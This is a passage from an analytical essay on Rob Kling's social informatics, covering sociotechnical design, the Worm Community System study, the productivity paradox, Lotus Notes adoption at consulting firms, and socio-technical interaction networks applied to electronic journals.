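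Kling admired such approaches for building commitment and for helping developers and users learn about each other's work, but he complained that they rarely brought ideas about computing, such as infrastructure, to the design meetings. A group of clerks might design excellent jobs for themselves without considering who would repair the terminals. This complaint is a little unfair to the Tavistock analysts, who included maintenance and supplies in their studies and wanted the work group to take charge of both. However, their solution suits a coal face or a weaving shed better than an office whose programmers work for another department and whose software comes from another company. Clerks in such an office cannot take charge of the software vendor, so they need some way to bargain with it.

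The two approaches also differ over conflict. Mumford writes that her method is hard to use when the parties are hostile or unwilling to cooperate. Kling's natural systems view treats some conflict as normal, so it should help a designer anticipate trouble like that at the paper plant. It offers less help in resolving such trouble, whereas Mumford had a procedure for getting people to meet and decide what to do.

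### Designers' authority over jobs and rewards

Few systems designers have the authority to rewrite a promotion policy, hire trainers or tell a middle manager to leave the machine operators alone. If social design requires that authority, most of the advice is addressed to people who can't carry it out.

The history of sociotechnical design makes this a serious objection. Mumford's earlier paper *Socio-Technical Design* describes a cotton mill in Ahmedabad, India, where workers took joint responsibility for a group of looms and productivity rose. When a Tavistock researcher visited in 1963, the old methods had returned because new managers were reluctant to give up power. In the 1970s, most projects depended on individuals at the top of a company who wanted industrial peace and were short of labor. In the 1980s, unemployment rose, firms turned to cutting costs, and interest in sociotechnical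 design weakened. Few trade unions had embraced the approach, since many feared it would reduce their influence. The designs often worked, but the designers could not keep them in place once the managers who wanted them left or changed their minds.

Kling (1996) gives a partial answer in *Content and Pedagogy in Teaching About the Social Aspects of Computerization*. In the 1950s and 1960s, most computing specialists worked far from the people who used their machines. Minicomputers and then personal computers brought more specialists close to ordinary workplaces, and Kling thought that a growing share of them could influence how people worked, for better or worse. He wanted universities to teach them how to use that influence. His example is a program that removes games from employees' computers. A specialist could just install it, or could first ask how the firm treats people who work unpaid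 overtime at home, and whether its managers would rather build commitment or enforce rules.

A specialist can raise the issue of unpaid overtime, but a manager decides what to do about it. Kling's stated aim in *Behind the Terminal* is to help systems analysts "make more effective recommendations", which is more modest than redesigning jobs and closer to what analysts can do. An analyst can include the cost of training in the budget, recommend a simpler program because nobody will be available to support a complex one, or warn that the people who must enter the data will gain nothing from it. Managers may ignore this advice, but they are more likely to act on it if they hear it before signing the contract.

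Norway gave part of the authority to the workers instead. Its laws required employers to inform unionized workers about new computer systems early in the planning and to give them places on design committees. Workers could also demand jobs that offered variety, a chance to learn and some power to decide. In the United States few white-collar workers belonged to unions, and Kling and Dunlop note that professionals were particularly hostile to unions. An American designer who wanted to redesign people's jobs along with the software usually had to persuade a manager first.

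## How the ideas were used and tested from 1995 to 2026

Some designers had willing users and no manager to persuade, but still had trouble getting their systems used. In the early 1990s, a team with a National Science Foundation grant built the Worm Community System for biologists who study *C. elegans*, a tiny transparent worm. It combined a genetic map, a newsletter, a directory and a database, and the developers spent several years adapting it to biologists' requests. Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist, and Karen Ruhleder, a management researcher, worked with the developers and studied more than 100 biologists in 25 laboratories. Star and Ruhleder (1994) reported in *Steps Towards an Ecology of Infrastructure* that most of the biologists liked the system, but most had not started to use it. Many preferred Gopher, a simpler program for finding information on the Internet.

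To explain this, Star and Ruhleder used Jewett and Kling's 1991 study of a research team, from which they took the view that infrastructure is "always a relation, never a thing". They do not cite the 1994 chapter, which had come out only a month earlier. A networked Unix workstation was infrastructure for the system's programmers, who used it without thinking about it, but for a biologist with a Macintosh it was an expense to justify and an operating system to learn. A developer might tell the biologist to "just throw up X Windows and ftp the file down", but the biologist would first have to find out what X Windows was, where to get it and how to copy a file across the network.

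Star and Ruhleder also sorted the obstacles into three levels, an idea they borrowed from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. At the first level, a laboratory lacks something it could obtain, such as a computer or an address. At the second, reasonable choices conflict, as when a laboratory buys the right workstation and finds that the campus computer center will not service it. The third level consists of lasting disagreements about how the field should work. For example, Star and Ruhleder suggested a directory of who was working on what, but some younger biologists feared that a rival would use it to beat them to a result.

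Money mainly solves the first kind of problem. The richest laboratory had a large grant to connect biologists across its campus but faced a year's wait for network connections, so its members strung the cables themselves. One of the poorest laboratories actively used the system on outdated IBM PCs because its head had grown up tinkering with crystal radios and enjoyed making such things work.

The biologists thought the obstacles were trivial. One of the researchers spent almost a week in a large city looking for users of the system at laboratories listed as user sites. She found none, though everybody knew of a user in some other laboratory. Some biologists said they were using the system when they only intended to, so a questionnaire would have greatly overstated its use.

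This fits poorly with Kling and Dunlop's advice to involve users in design, since the developers had done so for years. Star and Ruhleder recommend adding ethnographers to development teams, but this team already had two. Cost may also explain more of the outcome than Star and Ruhleder allow. Gopher ran on equipment that most campuses already supplied, so by 1994 a biologist could use it to get much of the same information without buying a workstation.

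### The productivity paradox

Kling, Star and colleagues later discussed system design and productivity in *Human Centered Systems in the Perspective of Organizational and Social Informatics* (1997), a chapter for a National Science Foundation report. "Social informatics" was a new name for the study of how people in particular institutions and cultures design and use information technologies, and with what consequences. The name came out of discussions among researchers in 1996. According to Kling's *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?* (1999), they chose it as "the least offensive alternative".

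Kling's main argument for the new field was the productivity paradox. By the late 1980s, American firms were putting about half of their capital spending into computers and telecommunications. Yet output per hour in nonfarm business, which had grown by 2.8 percent a year from 1960 to 1973, grew by only 1.1 percent a year from 1973 to 1996. Some economists thought the statistics missed the gains. Others thought the gains would come later or that firms had not yet bought enough equipment. Kling added explanations from his own research: many projects failed, few systems suited the way people worked, and managers underestimated the skilled labor needed to get any value from a computer. People also used the time they saved to write extra drafts and more detailed reports, which might have improved the work but did not increase measured output.

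Kling's best evidence came from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Loren Hitt. They found that heavily computerized firms with suitable working practices were more productive than average. Those with unsuitable practices were about 10 percent less productive than the well-organized ones, and did worse than firms that had not computerized heavily. This is close to what Kling and Jewett would have expected. However, good managers may choose both better working practices and better computers, so the gap does not show how much a badly organized firm would gain by changing its practices. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, but that fits the views of the economists who had predicted a delay at least as well as it fits Kling's.

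Evidence that people underestimate the skill computers require also came from households. Sara Kiesler and her colleagues followed ordinary families as they began to use the Internet. Over 70 percent of the households called the help desk, and interviews turned up many problems that nobody had called about. The researchers had expected initial computer skill to matter less over time, but after a year a lack of it still limited how much people used the Internet. Families with teenagers used it more, and Kling suspected that the teenagers were acting as unpaid technical support.

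### The same software at two consulting firms

Kling also returned to Lotus Notes, now using figures to explain the associates' reluctance to use it. Learning the program took 20 to 30 hours, and at $150 an hour an associate had to find a client willing to pay $3,000 to $4,500 for that time. Tax specialists in the Washington office, who had fixed salaries, used Notes a great deal. It let them send advice to the whole firm and show that their office was worth its cost. These specialists worked at Price Waterhouse, so the two groups belonged to the same company only if Kling had correctly identified the firm where Orlikowski studied the associates.

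Ernst & Young, a rival firm, organized the work differently. By 1997 it had 22 networks of consultants, each devoted to an industry or a type of project. Each network had a half-time "knowledge networker", a consultant on a short assignment who wrote up what colleagues had learned, pressed them to add more and removed outdated material. The firm designed jobs along with its databases, as Kling and Jewett recommended.

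The two cases are not comparable enough to be a good test of social design. Kling describes Ernst & Young's arrangements without saying how much its junior consultants contributed, and people had become more used to such software in the several years between the cases. He also doesn't say that Ernst & Young changed its promotion rules. It worked around the associates' incentives by paying somebody to collect the knowledge. That may be the more practical lesson, since a designer is more likely to get a half-time post approved than a new route to partnership.

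### Socio-technical interaction networks

In *Learning About Information Technologies and Social Change*, Kling (2000) cites the 1994 chapter as one of three reviews on which he based a table restating the old contrast in new words. For example, people who think of technology as a tool consider politics bad or irrelevant, while those who take the "sociotechnical" view consider it central and sometimes helpful.

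Kling then went beyond the web model. His earlier work had treated equipment as separate from the people and policies around it. He now suggested that complex technologies and their social surroundings are each partly made up of the other. For example, a class's online discussion board has built-in rules about who may read and post, and a university with 35,000 students could not run without its computers, heating and kitchens. Kling and his colleagues called such combinations socio-technical interaction networks.

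Kling's main example is a pair of electronic journals founded in 1997. Zoltan Nadasdy, a scientist at Rutgers University, designed the *Electronic Journal of Cognitive and Brain Sciences* to run without editors. His software turned each submission into a web page, and anonymous readers voted on whether to accept it. The *Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* had a well-known editor and the backing of a European association of researchers. Authors who submitted articles to it spent three months answering signed questions in public before a confidential review. It had accepted 58 articles by the end of 1999. Nadasdy's journal had accepted none and had six awaiting votes. Nadasdy had invited about 100 senior scientists to contribute, but none sent an article. He told Kling that the concept worked and that people just had to come around to it.

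The figure of 58 is puzzling because a year earlier Kling had reported five acceptances in 1997 and eight submissions in 1998. It is still clear which journal did better, but less clear why. Kling chose the two journals after he knew how they had turned out, and an established editor backed by a scholarly association would probably have attracted more authors under almost any review procedure. Kling's own explanation also separates the technical from the social. He says that the software worked at both journals and that they differed in whom authors could expect to reach. The older web model could have explained that difference.

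The new approach was more useful as a procedure. In *A bit more to it*, Kling, McKim and King (2003) came closer to the neat method that Kling had earlier been unable to offer analysts. Meyer lists its eight steps in *Socio-Technical Interaction Networks*. An analyst first identifies the people who will deal with the system, their main groups and their incentives, then looks for people the system leaves out and dealings that the participants would rather avoid. Next, the analyst finds out how these people already communicate and where the money comes from. The last two steps are to identify the technical choices that are still open and work out how each would fit the earlier findings. At the firm that installed Notes, an analyst would have reached the associates' incentives by the third step.

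Meyer and Kling applied the approach to an online archive where physicists post papers before publication. Its founders said that it made science more equal. Meyer and Kling examined who had posted papers over the years and found no such change among authors. Their study tested the founders' claim, since the posting records could have supported it, but did not test the network model they then used to explain the result.

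Kling died in 2003, and the approach spread slowly. Meyer counted ten published articles citing the 2003 paper by the end of 2005, and found that mainly Kling's close colleagues and former students had taken it up. They disagreed about whether an interaction network was something in the world or a diagram the analyst drew. Meyer also wondered whether the method needed a naive "standard model" to argue against. He denied that these models were straw men, partly because the contrast made the argument easier for people from other fields to follow. But a clear contrast can still be unfair to the other side, as some readers had told Kling in 1992.

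### Software developers, technologists and estate agents

In *The Computerization of Work*, Sawyer and Tapia (2002) share Kling's approach and cite much of his work, though not the 1994 chapter. They brought together ten years of research on developers of packaged software, six years on the technical staff of large organizations and four on American estate agents. They asked whether people used computers for control, production, coordination or access to information.

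People in all three occupations relied on computers to coordinate their work and find information, but often resisted being controlled by them. Developers disliked software that restricted how they changed shared code, and technical staff disliked project-control programs. Estate agents welcomed software that tracked visitors to their properties, but not software that let the franchise track the agents' sales. Their opinion of monitoring depended on who was doing it, as the natural systems view would suggest.

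Sawyer and Tapia also found that computers create extra work that continues after people have learned the system. Many of the technical staff were installing enterprise systems, which run ordering, finance and payroll from one database. They had to rewrite reports and build separate spreadsheets every day to supply what the new systems lacked. Managers seldom budgeted for this work because they expected the computers to save labor. Kling had said much the same about infrastructure, and Sawyer and Tapia's evidence covers several years in each occupation.

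If people in three such different jobs welcome software for coordination and resist software for control, a designer who knows what a program does can predict a good deal about how people will react to it, even without knowing the organization's history. This finding is closer to the discrete-entity model than Kling would have liked.

The pattern may not hold for people with less power. Software firms depended on their developers for revenue, and the estate agents were independent contractors, so the developers and agents could safely ignore programs they disliked. Sawyer and Tapia cite a 1989 study by Robert Kraut and colleagues of telephone operators, whose employer designed a system to reduce their numbers and limit their autonomy. The operators presumably could not refuse to use it. Sawyer and Tapia also do not report how often people used each function, and they call their conclusions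 "tentative propositions".

They advise designers who need control functions to tie them closely to coordination and access. An estate agency might, for instance, record sales through the calendar its agents already use. The agents would probably accept this more readily, but Clement had feared this when he called personal computers "Trojan horses".

### Criticism and practical design

Much of Kling's later writing was about how people talk about technology. In 1999 he complained about "vivid punditry" in magazines such as *Wired*, where George Gilder had celebrated a hundred-millionfold increase in computing power since the 1950s. With Suzanne Iacono, he studied "computerization movements", which spread beliefs about what computers would do for society. In a 1994 article on genres of writing about computerization, he argued that computing professionals tended to believe the most extreme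 accounts, whether hopeful or gloomy. Kling called one part of social informatics "critical", meaning that researchers should not automatically adopt the goals of the people who commission or design a system.

A practicing designer can't easily take a critic's position, because designers usually work for a manager who has already decided to buy a system, and a critic may conclude that the manager's reasons are bad. Kling still thought that criticism would make designers better at their jobs. In a 2002 paper on professional education, he argued that a more critical understanding among computing professionals could have prevented or reduced many of the disappointments of the 1990s, from business reengineering projects to online courses.

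That is plausible where the sponsors were simply mistaken. It would have helped less in the southern city that used its welfare system to bargain with federal auditors, because a designer there would still have had to decide whether to help.

*The Evolution of Social Informatics Research (1984-2013)* (2014) describes social informatics as an approach "without definite overarching principles". Researchers could therefore borrow whatever theory suited a case, but the approach did not develop into a set of design rules, so designers had little they could apply directly. It is also hard to say what finding would count against the approach as a whole.
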